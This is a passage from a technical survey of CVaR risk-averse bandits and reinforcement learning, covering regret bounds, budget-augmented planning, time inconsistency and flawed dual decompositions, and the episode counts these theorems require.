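*Instantiating Bayesian CVaR lower bounds in Interactive Decision Making Problems* (Bongole, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2026) had earlier proved a lower bound of c√K for bandits with two Gaussian arms, using the general method of *Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (2026). The factor c rises from 0.07 at α = 1 to only 0.19 as α goes to 0, so this bound does not capture the growth with ln(1/α).

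The table shows how much the bounds grow when α falls from 0.1 to 0.001, for 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and 100 billion episodes.

| Quantity | Factor of increase |
|---|---|
| CVaR of the regret, upper bound | 1.14 |
| CVaR of the regret, lower bound | 2.5 |
| CVaR regret, at the rate 1/√α | 10 |

The number of episodes is so large because the upper bound exceeds K, the largest possible regret, until about 43 billion episodes. The upper bound's leading term has an extra factor of order √ln(1/α) compared with the lower bound. The lower bound does not grow with S because its construction has only three states.

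CVaR regret depends on α so differently from the CVaR of regret because its tail consists of the worst outcomes of individual episodes rather than the worst whole runs. The learner has to estimate the average of those outcomes from the small share of its data that falls in the tail. For the CVaR of regret, the learner only needs to estimate means, and every episode helps with that. A very bad run requires misleading results in many episodes, and the probability of this falls exponentially with their number.

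### CVaR over uncertain models

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) applies CVaR to the learner's uncertainty about its environment. The learner has a posterior distribution over models of the environment. For each action, it averages the expected value over the worst α share of models. In problems with several steps, it repeats this calculation at every step.

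The table shows the idea for an arm whose reward is 1 or 0, with α = 0.05 and a uniform prior on the probability of a 1.

| Pulls so far | Failures | Posterior mean | CVaR over models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

After 10,000 pulls, the learner's estimate of the failure rate is almost exact, so hardly any pessimism remains. But the arm still fails 3% of the time, and the CVaR of its rewards is 0.4. Wang and Zhou prove that the pessimism shrinks in proportion to 1/√N after N observations. When the posterior is close to normal, the pessimism is about 2.1 standard deviations at α = 0.05 and 3.4 at α = 0.001, so it grows slowly as α shrinks.

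A learner that always maximised this CVaR could fail to explore. In the example, an untried arm has a value of 0.025, so the learner would never choose it over a safe arm that pays 0.6. Wang and Zhou therefore estimate the CVaR from about 1/α random draws from the posterior, which sometimes makes an uncertain arm look good. At α = 1, this is ordinary Thompson sampling. At α = 0.05, the estimate is the lowest of 20 draws. For an untried arm, the probability that this estimate exceeds 0.6 is 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million.

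The difficulty also appears in Wang and Zhou's bound on ordinary regret for bandits where the best arm depends on a changing context. The bound grows like √K up to logarithms, but it contains a factor of about 19^(1 + 1/α), which is about 7,000 at α = 0.5 and grows as α shrinks. The proof also requires enlarging the posterior variance, and in simulations the algorithm did much worse with the enlarged variance than without it. For problems with several steps, Wang and Zhou add an exploration bonus and get a bound that depends on α only logarithmically.

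In the simulations, this kind of caution seemed to help most when data were scarce. With ten arms, the learner with α = 0.1 had the lowest ordinary regret after about 50,000 rounds but the highest after 200,000, worse even than Thompson sampling. In Frozen Lake, a game in which a player crosses slippery ice with four holes, the best α depended on how hard it was to leave a hole. Among the values tested, α = 0.01 was best when 10% of attempts to leave succeeded, and α = 0.2 was best when 60% or 80% did. At those higher rates, falling in did less harm, and the player learned from it how easy it was to get out. The computation took 253 seconds at α = 0.01, compared with 34 at α = 0.1 and 10 for Thompson sampling.

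### Bad outcomes during training

The next table uses the earlier two-armed example to compare two learners over 10,000 rounds, with α = 0.05. One learner always pulls the safe arm, which always pays 0.6, and the other always pulls the risky arm, which pays 1 with probability 0.97 and 0 otherwise.

| Quantity | Better if | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR regret | low | 0 | 2,000 |
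| CVaR of the pooled rewards | high | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| CVaR of the ordinary regret | low | 3,700 | 0 |
| CVaR over models, after 10,000 pulls | high | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| Expected number of failures | low | 0 | 300 |

Only the pooled CVaR depends directly on the rewards the learner received. It falls as failures make up more of the worst 5% of rounds. But the objective is its expected value over runs, so runs with few failures can offset a run with many.

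The CVaR of the ordinary regret is 0 for the learner with 300 failures, because the risky arm has the higher mean. A bound on this CVaR limits the mean reward lost in the worst runs, but not how often the learner fails. CVaR over models penalizes failures that the data have not yet ruled out. Once the failure rate is known, the learner still chooses an arm that sometimes fails if its mean is high enough.

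A bound on CVaR regret limits how often the learner chooses the risky arm. Each pull of that arm adds 0.2 to the regret and fails with probability 0.03, so a CVaR regret of 1,000 corresponds to 5,000 pulls and an average of 150 failures. But if the arm with the best CVaR also fails sometimes, a learner with zero CVaR regret still fails at that arm's rate.

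## Planning for the CVaR of an episode's total return

When all the transition probabilities are known, dynamic programming can find the policy with the best mean return. It works backwards from the last step, using the Bellman equations to compute the highest expected future reward from each state. The reward already collected adds the same constant to every option, so it does not affect the choice. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that the usual Bellman equations fail for CVaR, because the best action can depend on the reward already collected.

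### Why the state is not enough

In a two-step example with α = 0.1, the agent has no choice at the first step. The first reward is 0 with probability 0.1, 0.3 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.5, and the next state is always the same. In that state, the agent chooses between a safe action that gives a reward of 0.2 and a risky action that gives 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The risky action has the higher mean, 0.3.

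| Policy at the second step | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Always risky | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Risky after a first reward of 0, otherwise safe | 0.30 | 0.58 |

If the agent always plays safe, the worst tenth of episodes are those with a first reward of 0, and they all return 0.2. Gambling in those episodes raises their average to 0.3. Gambling after a first reward of 0.3 is a mistake because it would lower some returns from 0.5 to 0.3 and bring them into the tail.

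A policy that depends only on the state must act the same way after each of the three first rewards. Randomising does not help, because a mixture of the return distributions in the first two rows cannot have a CVaR above 0.2, the higher of their two CVaRs.

### A plan that stops looking best

Under the best plan, the agent gambles after a first reward of 0. But if the agent recomputes CVaR at α = 0.1 after that reward, the safe action has a value of 0.2 and the gamble has a value of 0, because the gamble fails 40% of the time. An agent that then switches to the safe action lowers its CVaR, as measured from the start, from 0.3 to 0.2. This conflict between the original plan and the later calculation is called time inconsistency.

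The two calculations average over different episodes. Episodes with a first reward of 0 make up the entire worst tenth, so the calculation from the start depends only on their mean return. The later calculation averages over only the worst tenth of those episodes, which is 1% of all episodes. An agent maximizing iterated CVaR, which applies CVaR again at every step, would choose the safe action here.

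### Fixing the threshold first

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, solve the problem with the threshold formula. The best CVaR is a maximum over policies and thresholds, and two maxima can be taken in either order:

CVaR⋆ = max over b of { b − (1/α) · min over π of E[(b − R(π))⁺] }.

For a fixed b, the inner problem is an ordinary one, with a single cost at the end of the episode equal to the shortfall. The only thing the agent needs to remember from the past is its remaining budget, which is b minus the reward collected so far. The state and the remaining budget together form the augmented state, on which dynamic programming works again. In the version for rewards that Wang and colleagues give, the recursion is

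V_{H+1}(s, b) = b⁺,

V_h(s, b) = min over a of E[V_{h+1}(s′, b − r)],

where r and s′ are the reward and next state that follow action a in state s. The planner computes V₁ at the initial state s₁ for every b and chooses the b that maximises b − V₁(s₁, b)/α. During the episode, the agent subtracts each reward from its budget and takes the minimising action for its current state and budget. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy has a lower expected shortfall for the chosen b, however it uses the history. Bäuerle and Ott work with discounted costs, so they also divide the remaining threshold by the discount factor at each step.

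In the example, an agent that reaches the second step with a positive budget c has an expected shortfall of (c − 0.2)⁺ if it plays safe and 0.4c + 0.6(c − 0.5)⁺ if it gambles. The safe action is better for c below 1/3 and the gamble for c above 1/3. V₂(c) is the smaller of the two values, and zero if c is zero or negative. At the first step,

V₁(b) = 0.1·V₂(b) + 0.4·V₂(b − 0.3) + 0.5·V₂(b − 0.5).

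For b = 0.5, the three budgets at the second step are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The first has an expected shortfall of 0.2 and the others have none, so V₁ = 0.02 and the threshold formula gives 0.5 − 0.02/0.1 = 0.3.

| Threshold b | V₁(b) | b − V₁(b)/α at α = 0.1 | b − V₁(b)/α at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.016 | 0.24 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | **0.30** | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.070 | −0.10 | 0.46 |
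| 0.7 | 0.104 | −0.34 | **0.492** |
| 0.8 | 0.180 | −1.00 | 0.44 |

Only the last step uses the tail fraction α, so one run of the recursion gives the best policy for every α. At α = 0.5, the agent starts with a budget of 0.7, gambles after a first reward of 0 or 0.3, and plays safe after a first reward of 0.5.

The expression in the threshold formula is concave in b for a single policy, but it may not be when the policy is optimised separately for each b. In the last column, it is flat between b = 0.5 and b = 0.6 before it rises to its maximum, so the planner has to check all values of b instead of stopping when a small change brings no improvement.

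Bäuerle and Ott note that a decision maker can express risk aversion by fixing the budget b instead of α. This can avoid time inconsistency because, under the recursion, the rest of the plan stays optimal for the updated budget. After a first reward of 0 in the example, the budget is still 0.5 and the gamble is still the best action. In terms of CVaR, the agent now behaves as if its tail fraction were more than 2/3, the level above which the gamble's CVaR exceeds 0.2.

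### What happens once the budget is used up

With b = 0.5, a first reward of 0.5 brings the remaining budget to zero. Rewards cannot be negative, so the shortfall will be zero whatever the agent does next. The agent is therefore indifferent between the safe action, the gamble and a third action that gives no reward. The whole policy has a CVaR of 0.3 in all three cases, but its mean return is 0.58 with the safe action, 0.63 with the gamble and 0.48 with the third action.

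An agent maximises the mean when it is so far behind its threshold that the rewards it can still collect cannot exceed its budget, because each extra unit of reward then reduces the shortfall by one unit. Caution matters only when those rewards could either exceed the budget or fall short of it.

At small α, the threshold is a low quantile of the return, so most episodes end above it and many can use up their budget early. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) shows that several policies can share the optimal CVaR, and proposes choosing the one with the highest expected return. In tests on four problems, this improved the expected return while keeping the CVaR optimal. For a given b, a planner can do the same in the recursion by breaking ties between actions in favour of the higher expected return.

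### Rounding the budget

The remaining budget can take any value between 0 and 1, so the augmented problem generally has infinitely many states. In the example, all rewards are multiples of 0.1, so a grid of width 0.1 is exact. Wang and colleagues round other rewards up to multiples of a small width η, which keeps the budget on a grid of about 1/η points. The agent still acts in the real environment and uses the rounded rewards only to update its budget.

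Rounding adds at most η per step, or Hη over an episode. The resulting loss in CVaR is at most Hη, though Wang and colleagues give the weaker bound Hη/α. The true return is never more than Hη below the rounded one, and subtracting Hη from every outcome lowers CVaR by exactly Hη, so the policy's true CVaR is at most Hη below its computed value. That computed value is the best CVaR in the rounded problem, which Wang and colleagues show is at least as high as the best in the true problem.

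One pass of the recursion takes on the order of S²AH/η² operations, because the planner sums over next states and possible rewards for every state, action, step and budget. If each reward is a fixed function of the state and action, the planner doesn't need to sum over rewards, and the count falls to the order of S²AH/η. The table shows the number of operations for S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, α = 0.05 and a rounding error of at most 0.01.

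| Error bound used to choose η | Grid points | Operations, random rewards | Operations, fixed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hη/α | 20,000 | 1.6 trillion | 80 million |
| Hη | 1,000 | 4 billion | 4 million |

Planning for the mean takes about 4,000 operations in the same problem. A learner that does not know the transitions and replans before every episode must run the planning pass K times.

This kind of planning remains in use, although many authors have considered it inefficient because of the extra continuous variable and have looked for alternatives. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) plans for static risk measures on a state that includes the total cost so far, which carries the same information as the remaining budget once b is fixed.

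### Static CVaR as protection against a wrong model

The dual form of CVaR multiplies the probability of each episode by a factor of at most 1/α, and this factor can be split among the episode's steps. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) describes an adversary who multiplies the transition probabilities at each step. The new probabilities must sum to one, and the product of the multipliers along any path must be at most 1/α. The CVaR of a policy's return is the lowest expected return the adversary can cause.

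For the policy that always gambles in the example, with the random rewards counted as part of the transitions, the adversary raises the probability of a first reward of 0 from 0.1 to 0.4, raises that of 0.3 from 0.4 to 0.6, and makes the gamble always fail. On the worst path, where the first reward is 0 and the gamble fails, the adversary multiplies the probabilities by 4 and 2.5, and the product is 10, the most allowed. The expected return is then 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, which equals the policy's CVaR.

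Such a split always exists. Let Z be the weight that the dual form gives to a whole episode, and let the multiplier at each step be the expected value of Z given the history through that step, divided by its expected value given the history before that step. The product of these multipliers is Z. They can depend on the entire history, whereas Chow and colleagues state the result for multipliers that depend only on the step and two successive states. Their proof requires history-dependent multipliers, because episodes with different rewards so far can pass through the same state.

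Static CVaR is less pessimistic than a criterion that allows the worst change at every step, because the product of the changes is limited. At α = 0.1, the adversary could raise the probability of every bad transition by 26% in a 10-step episode, but by only 2.3% in a 100-step episode. The guarantee covers the mean return in the changed environment, not its CVaR, and the adversary cannot introduce transitions that have zero probability in the model.

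Chow and colleagues tested this robustness on a grid of 3,312 positions with 80 obstacles. They planned routes on the original map, then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5 and simulated 400 trips. The risk-neutral policy failed on more than 120 trips, while the policy for α = 0.11 failed on 5. Their successful trips had average costs of 18.1 and 18.9, respectively.

### Decompositions that fail when choosing a policy

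Chow and colleagues computed these routes with a different kind of dynamic programming, which carries the tail fraction itself as the extra state variable. If the adversary multiplies the probability of the next state s′ by z(s′), the tail fraction there becomes αz(s′). For a fixed policy that does not look at this running tail fraction,

CVaR_α(R) = min over z of Σ p(s′) · z(s′) · CVaR_{αz(s′)}(R given s′),

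where the sum is over next states. This explains the gamble in the two-step example. If the adversary spends its whole factor of 10 on making the first reward 0, the tail fraction rises from 0.1 to 1, and the best action is the one with the higher mean.

The approach seemed attractive because a tail fraction always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the scale of the rewards. Chow and colleagues put a maximum over actions inside the minimum over z and claimed that this gives the optimal CVaR. Several later algorithms relied on that claim. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that it is false, however finely one divides the range of tail fractions. The agent must choose its policy before the adversary chooses z, but the recursion lets it choose afterwards, which can make the computed value too high.

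Their counterexample has α = 0.5 and two equally likely starting states. In the first, the agent can accept a return of 0 or take a gamble that yields 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise. The second always yields 10. Accepting 0 gives a CVaR of 0, since the worst half of episodes are those that start in the first state. The gamble gives a CVaR of −14. The best CVaR is therefore 0, but the recursion computes 4.

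Let w be the probability that the adversary gives to the first state. An agent that accepts 0 has an expected return of 10 − 10w, so the adversary would choose w = 1. The recursion lets the agent switch to the gamble when w is large, because the gamble has a mean of 40. The adversary's best choice is then w = 0.6, where both actions are worth 4. No policy can achieve this value, because the agent cannot change its action in response to w.

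The error can also lead to a bad policy. In a second example by Hau and colleagues, again with α = 0.5, the recursion computes a CVaR of 100 for a policy whose true CVaR is 0, although another action would have given a CVaR of 50. The loss can be arbitrarily large, and examples exist for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the error to how such a policy reacts to the running tail fraction. In the second example, the policy takes one action in the first state if the tail fraction is at most 0.5 and another if it is higher. In the recursion, an adversary that gives this state more weight also raises the tail fraction, which makes the policy switch actions. In a real episode, the tail fraction stays at its planned value of 0.5, so the policy never switches. They prove that the computed value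 is never below the policy's true CVaR. It is exact if the policy ignores the tail fraction.

The error does not affect the interpretation of CVaR as robustness, or the failure counts in the grid experiment, which came from simulated trips. Hau and colleagues point out that it also does not affect planning with a remaining budget, because that method exchanges two maxima instead of a maximum and a minimum. They also show that carrying the tail fraction does work for optimising a quantile, which can be written as a maximum over ways to divide the tail among the next states.

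Carrying the tail fraction does not always allow a single policy to be optimal for every initial α, although this was supposed to be another of its advantages. Godbout and Durand show this with the second example, where the best policies for initial tail fractions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 reach the same state with the same running tail fraction of 0.5 but each need a different action there. Budget-based planning gives an optimal policy for every tail fraction in a single pass, because its recursion does not contain α and only the starting budget changes, although Godbout and Durand describe it as limited to one α at a time.

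## Regret when the transitions of the decision process are unknown

A learner that does not know the transition probabilities must estimate them from its own episodes and plan with the estimates. For static CVaR, the best guaranteed regret in this setting is of order √(SAK/α) for large K, up to logarithmic factors. This is √(1/α) times the risk-neutral rate √(SAK), the same factor as in bandits. Three papers led to this rate, and their algorithms all plan on the augmented state. The rate applies only to very long runs. In an example with 10 states and α = 0.01, the constants and smaller terms in the latest theorem raise the number of episodes needed from a few hundred thousand to more than 10¹⁵.

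### The first bound

Bastani, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved the first regret bound for this setting in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner builds an optimistic model of the environment before every episode. For each state and action, it subtracts a margin from the estimated probability of every next state and moves the removed probability to an extra state. The agent never leaves this state and receives the maximum reward there at every step. The learner also lowers the estimated distribution function of each reward, as CVaR-UCB does for a bandit arm. It then plans in this model and follows the resulting policy. Actions with few observations look attractive because the model moves most of their probability to the extra state.

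To bound the regret, the proof has to convert errors in the model into errors in CVaR. Bastani and colleagues do this by writing the objective as an integral of the distribution function. For returns between 0 and 1, their formula becomes

CVaR_α(X) = 1 − ∫₀¹ min(F(x)/α, 1) dx.

For the earlier risky option, F is 0.03 everywhere between 0 and 1, so at α = 0.05 the formula gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. As in the DKW bound, an error of η in F changes CVaR by at most η/α. The error in F is at most the expected sum of the errors in the transition probabilities and reward distributions over the steps of an episode. The formula contains no quantile, so it holds for distributions with jumps.

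After dividing by H to put returns between 0 and 1, the regret bound is of order

√(S³AHK)/α.

The dependence on K and A is the best possible, but the bound is larger than √(SAK/α) by a factor of S√(H/α). The factor S arises because the margin for each next state is of order 1/√N after N tries of an action, so the model moves up to S/√N of probability in total to the perfect state. With 10 states, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, the margin after 1,000 tries is still 0.106. If the action leads to each of the 10 states with probability 0.1, the model moves all of the probability to the perfect state, and the action appears flawless.

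Bastani and colleagues tested the algorithm on a frozen lake with four paths of equal length. The riskiest path gives a reward of 6 and succeeds 72.9% of the time, and the next gives a reward of 4 and succeeds 81% of the time. At α = 0.33 their CVaRs are 1.07 and 1.70, so a learner that maximises the mean settles on the riskiest path even though its CVaR is lower. Regret kept growing for this learner and for one that planned for CVaR without optimism, but levelled off within 40 episodes for the optimistic CVaR learner. The margins from the proof would still be about 0.4 after 40 visits, which would make this hardly possible, so the experiment probably used smaller ones.

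### A tree of choices

Wang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better than √(SAK/α) in general. The hard problem in their proof is a tree. The agent starts at the root, and each of the A actions leads to a different branch. After H − 1 moves it reaches a leaf, where it chooses one last action and receives the only reward, which is 0 or 1. With A = 4 and H = 3, the tree has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 states and 64 possible sequences of actions.

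Each sequence acts as one arm of a bandit, because it always leads to the same final reward distribution and the learner finds out nothing about the others. The bandit lower bound therefore applies with Aᴴ arms. The tree has S = 1 + A + … + Aᴴ⁻¹ states, so Aᴴ − 1 equals S(A − 1), and the expected regret on the hardest such problem is at least

(1/(24e)) · √(S(A − 1)K/α).

The theorem covers α below 1/2. Its stated condition on K is too weak, as in the bandit case, but K ≥ S(A − 1)/α suffices. The number of states in the tree grows exponentially with H. For longer episodes, one can use a shallower tree and have the agent spend the remaining steps in a state without rewards.

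This problem also differs from the setting of the upper bounds that follow. In the tree, the learner knows where each action leads but not the reward distribution of the last action. The upper bounds assume that the learner knows all reward distributions and must estimate the transitions. If the final rewards in the tree were known, the learner would have nothing left to learn. The tree can be changed to fit the assumption by letting the last action lead, with unknown probabilities, to a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward 0. The rewards are then known, and the same argument gives the same bound with two extra states and one extra step.

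### How CVaR-UCBVI works

Wang and colleagues' algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, replaces the perfect state with an exploration bonus. It keeps a low, and therefore optimistic, estimate V↓ of the smallest achievable expected shortfall for every step, state and budget. Before each episode, the learner does the following:

1. It counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and uses the observed shares as estimated transition probabilities.
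2. It sets the shortfall after the last step to b⁺, where b is the remaining budget.
3. Working backwards from the last step, it computes the average of V↓ over next states and rewards for every state, budget and action, then subtracts the bonus.
4. It selects the action with the lowest result and stores that result as the new V↓, or 0 if it is negative.
5. It chooses the threshold b̂ that maximises b − V↓(s₁, b)/α, where s₁ is the initial state.

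It then plays the episode with b̂ as its starting budget.

The simplest bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality and equals √(L/N), where N is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state and L = ln(HSAK/δ). It does not depend on b or α. The learner knows how the budget changes, so every visit to a state improves the transition estimates for all budgets, and the learner does not need to explore different budgets separately.

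Two inequalities reduce the regret to an error in V↓. The best CVaR is at most b̂ − V↓(s₁, b̂)/α, because V↓ is never too high and b̂ maximises this expression. The CVaR of the chosen policy is at least b̂ − V(s₁, b̂)/α, where V is the policy's true expected shortfall, because CVaR is a maximum over thresholds. Subtracting one from the other gives

regret in episode k ≤ Wₖ/α, with Wₖ = V(s₁, b̂) − V↓(s₁, b̂).

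To bound the width Wₖ, Wang and colleagues follow the error through the steps of the episode. Each step adds at most two bonuses and a correction of at most 2HSL/N. It also multiplies the error from later steps by at most 1 + 1/H, and over H steps these factors multiply to at most e. Summing over all episodes, with HK visits spread over SA pairs of states and actions, gives

Regret(K) ≤ 4eL√(SAHK)/α + 10eS²AHL²/α

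with probability at least 1 − δ. This removes the extra factor S from the first bound, but a factor of √(H/α) remains.

### Using the variance of the next state

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the next state could change the expected shortfall by as much as 1 at every step. The Bernstein bonus instead uses the observed variation, and its main term is √(2vL/N), where v is the variance of V↓ across next states under the estimated transitions. The learner cannot compute the variance of the true shortfall, so it also keeps a high estimate V↑, which it computes by adding the bonus instead of subtracting it. A second term in the bonus grows with the squared difference between V↑ and V↓, and a third is L/N.

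The earlier two-armed example shows the difference between the Hoeffding and Bernstein bonuses. Suppose the safe action leads to a state that pays 0.6, while the risky action leads with probability 0.03 to a state that pays 0 and otherwise to one that pays 1. With α = 0.05, the risky action looks better than the safe one while its estimated shortfall at b = 1 is below 0.02. The true value is 0.03, so the bonus must fall below 0.01. For a million episodes and δ = 0.05, L is 19.6. The Hoeffding bonus falls below 0.01 after about 196,000 tries of the risky action, while the sum of the first and third Bernstein terms does so after about 15,000, because the variance is only 0.03 × 0.97. This count ignores the second term, the bonuses at the later states and any uncertainty about the safe action.

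Over a whole episode, the saving comes from the law of total variance. The expected final shortfall changes as the agent observes the outcome of each step, and the expected variances of these changes add up to the variance of the final shortfall. This total is at most 1, however many steps there are. Suppose each of 10 steps is equally likely to add 0 or 0.1 to the return. At b = 1, each step has a variance of 0.0025 and the total is 0.025, while the Hoeffding bonus is as large as if each step had a variance of order 1.

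Let vₖ be the variance of the final shortfall (b̂ − R)⁺ in episode k, where R is the return. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the sum of the bonuses, then gives a leading term of order

(1/α) · √(SA · Σₖ vₖ).

Since vₖ is at most 1, the sum is at most K and the rate is √(SAK)/α. This removes the factor √H and matches the risk-neutral rate at α = 1. Reaching √(SAK/α) requires showing that vₖ is typically of order α.

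### Why a factor of 1/√α remained

In a bandit, the proof works at the true quantile, so the corresponding variance is at most α. The regret splits into the bonus and the error of the plug-in estimate. Wang and colleagues could not split the regret this way for CVaR-UCBVI, because V↓ mixes estimates from many states and isn't the shortfall of any sample of returns. They needed to control the variance at the threshold b̂ that the learner chose.

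That threshold can be well above the quantile. Wang and colleagues bounded vₖ by the probability that the return is at most b̂. This probability can be as large as 1, so without further assumptions they had to use 1 as the bound.

Their sharper theorem assumes that the return has a probability density of at least p everywhere, for every policy and every starting budget. The expression b − E[(b − R)⁺]/α then curves downwards at a rate of at least p/α, so a threshold that nearly maximises it must be close to the quantile. The squared distance between them is at most 2Wₖ/p, and this gives

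vₖ ≤ 2α + 4Wₖ/p.

The widths Wₖ shrink as the learner gathers data, so the leading term of the regret improves to 12eL√(SAK/α). A small p increases only the lower-order terms.

The assumption excludes any problem in which some policy's return has only finitely many possible values, such as a game with a fixed set of scores. This includes the tree, where the return is 0 or 1. The matching upper and lower bounds therefore applied to different problems. Wang and colleagues left open whether one could drop the assumption by avoiding the quantile.

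### Chen's argument

In August 2026, Chen showed that this is possible without changing the algorithm. Chen compares the chosen threshold with b = 0, which is always available.

With a starting budget of 0, no policy can have a shortfall, since rewards are never negative. The smallest achievable shortfall is therefore 0. V↓ is never above that value, and the algorithm never lets it fall below 0, so V↓(s₁, 0) = 0. The expression that the learner maximises, b − V↓(s₁, b)/α, is then also 0 at b = 0. Since b̂ is the maximiser, its value there cannot be negative:

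b̂ − V↓(s₁, b̂)/α ≥ 0, so V↓(s₁, b̂) ≤ αb̂ ≤ α.

Let Y = (b̂ − R)⁺ be the final shortfall when the learner plays the episode. It lies between 0 and 1, so Y² ≤ Y, and its variance is at most its mean. That mean is the policy's true expected shortfall, which exceeds the estimate V↓(s₁, b̂) by Wₖ. Therefore

vₖ ≤ E[Y²] ≤ E[Y] = V↓(s₁, b̂) + Wₖ ≤ α + Wₖ.

This holds wherever b̂ lies relative to the quantile. The width Wₖ is needed because the learner can choose a very poor threshold early on. Before it has any data, V↓ is 0 for every budget and the learner chooses b̂ = 1. If the policy returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, the variance of Y is 0.25, which is far above a small α but below Wₖ, which is 0.5.

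Chen illustrates the argument with the earlier example of a return that is 0 with probability α and 1 otherwise. Every threshold between 0 and 1 is optimal for this return, so the learner may choose b̂ = 1. The older bound on the variance is the probability that R ≤ b̂, which is 1 because the return never exceeds 1. But the shortfall is 1 when the return is 0 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is α(1 − α). At α = 0.01, this is 0.0099, about a hundred times smaller than the older bound. The older bound is larger because it includes the probability that R = 1, where there is no shortfall.

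Adding up the variances gives at most αK plus the sum of the widths. The Bernstein analysis already contains a cruder estimate of that sum, of order √(SAHK) for large K, which does not depend on the variances. Substituting both into the leading term gives √(SAK/α) plus a remainder that grows only like K^(1/4). With all constants, Chen's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret(K) ≤ 25L√(SAK/α) + 300·SAHK^(1/4)L²/α + 400·S²AHL³/α,

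where L is ln(HSAK/δ), or 1 if that is larger. The theorem applies to discrete, continuous and mixed returns, so it covers the repaired version of the tree. The first term matches the lower bound in S, A, K and α, up to logarithms. The other two keep the factor 1/α.

Chen also proves the result for a version that rounds rewards up to multiples of η, which adds KHη/α to the regret bound. Wang and colleagues suggest η = 1/√K, which requires on the order of S²AHK² operations in total.

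### How many episodes the theorem requires

Take S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, and suppose the learner wants an average regret of at most 0.1 per episode. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the rate √(SAK/α) suggests

K = SA/(αε²) = 40/(0.01 × 0.01) = 400,000.

The number of episodes grows like 1/α, the square of the regret's 1/√α factor, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) also notes.

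The first term of Chen's theorem takes far more episodes to fall to 0.1 per episode, about 3 × 10¹¹, because its coefficient 25L is about 890 and the number of episodes needed grows with the square of that coefficient. All three terms together fall to 0.1 per episode after about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ episodes, which would take about 52 years on a simulator running a million episodes per second.

At that point, the leading term contributes only 0.002 to the guaranteed average regret, the K^(1/4) term 0.090, and the last term 0.008. For fewer than about 7 × 10¹³ episodes, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds K, the largest possible regret.

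The next table gives the corresponding numbers for the older bounds.

| Algorithm and proof | Leading term, without logarithms | Episodes for an average regret of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a perfect state, 2022 | √(S³AHK)/α | about 10¹⁴ |
| CVaR-UCBVI, Hoeffding bonus, 2023 | √(SAHK)/α | 8 × 10¹³ |
| CVaR-UCBVI, Bernstein bonus, 2023 proof without the density assumption | √(SAK)/α | 9 × 10¹⁴ |
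| CVaR-UCBVI, Bernstein bonus, 2026 proof | √(SAK/α) | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |

The bound with the best leading term requires the most episodes. The Hoeffding version requires the fewest because its bound has no K^(1/4) term. The last two rows give bounds for the same algorithm, so both apply to it, and the older one is stronger at this accuracy. Chen's bound becomes smaller than the older one only after about 3 × 10¹⁷ episodes, when the guaranteed average regret is already near 0.002. The leading term in Chen's bound exceeds its K^(1/4) term after about 5 × 10²² episodes, when the guaranteed average regret is below 10⁻⁶.

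These numbers are what the proofs guarantee, and the algorithms may need far fewer episodes. The figure of 400,000 is not a proven minimum, because the lower bound never exceeds 0.016 per episode in the range where it holds. Chen's theorem establishes how the worst-case regret depends on α when K is very large and α is fixed, but it gives little information about how long a learner must train in a problem of this size.

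### Known rewards and a finite number of states

The theorems for CVaR-UCBVI assume that rewards are nonnegative, that the return never exceeds 1, and that S and A are small enough to keep a separate count for every state-action pair. They also assume that transition probabilities are the same at every step. If these probabilities differ between steps, the learner can treat each combination of a state and a step as a separate state, which replaces S with SH in the bounds.

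Knowing the reward distributions is a strong assumption because it excludes ordinary bandits. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm does not need it. If there are only m possible rewards, one can remove the assumption for CVaR-UCBVI by including the reward in the next state and giving it to the learner one step later. The learner then estimates the reward probabilities as transition probabilities, but the problem has m times as many states.

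Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that never observes rewards. After each episode, it only learns whether a person preferred that episode to a fixed reference episode, and an adversary may flip up to C of these answers. The total reward is a linear function of d known features. With known transitions, the regret is of order

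(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα),

where κ measures how strongly the answers depend on the difference in reward. The two terms depend differently on α because of the weights in the dual form of CVaR. These weights average 1, so their mean square is at most 1/α, and this leads to the factor √(1/α) for ordinary estimation errors. But a single episode can have a weight of 1/α, and an adversary's false answers can distort the reward estimates for precisely those episodes.

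Learning the transitions adds a term of order (H/α)(SA + S√(AK)). For large K, this term exceeds √(SAK/α) by a factor of H√(S/α), which is about 316 in the example above. The sharper dependence on α therefore does not yet extend to this setting.

### Tail fractions that shrink as K grows

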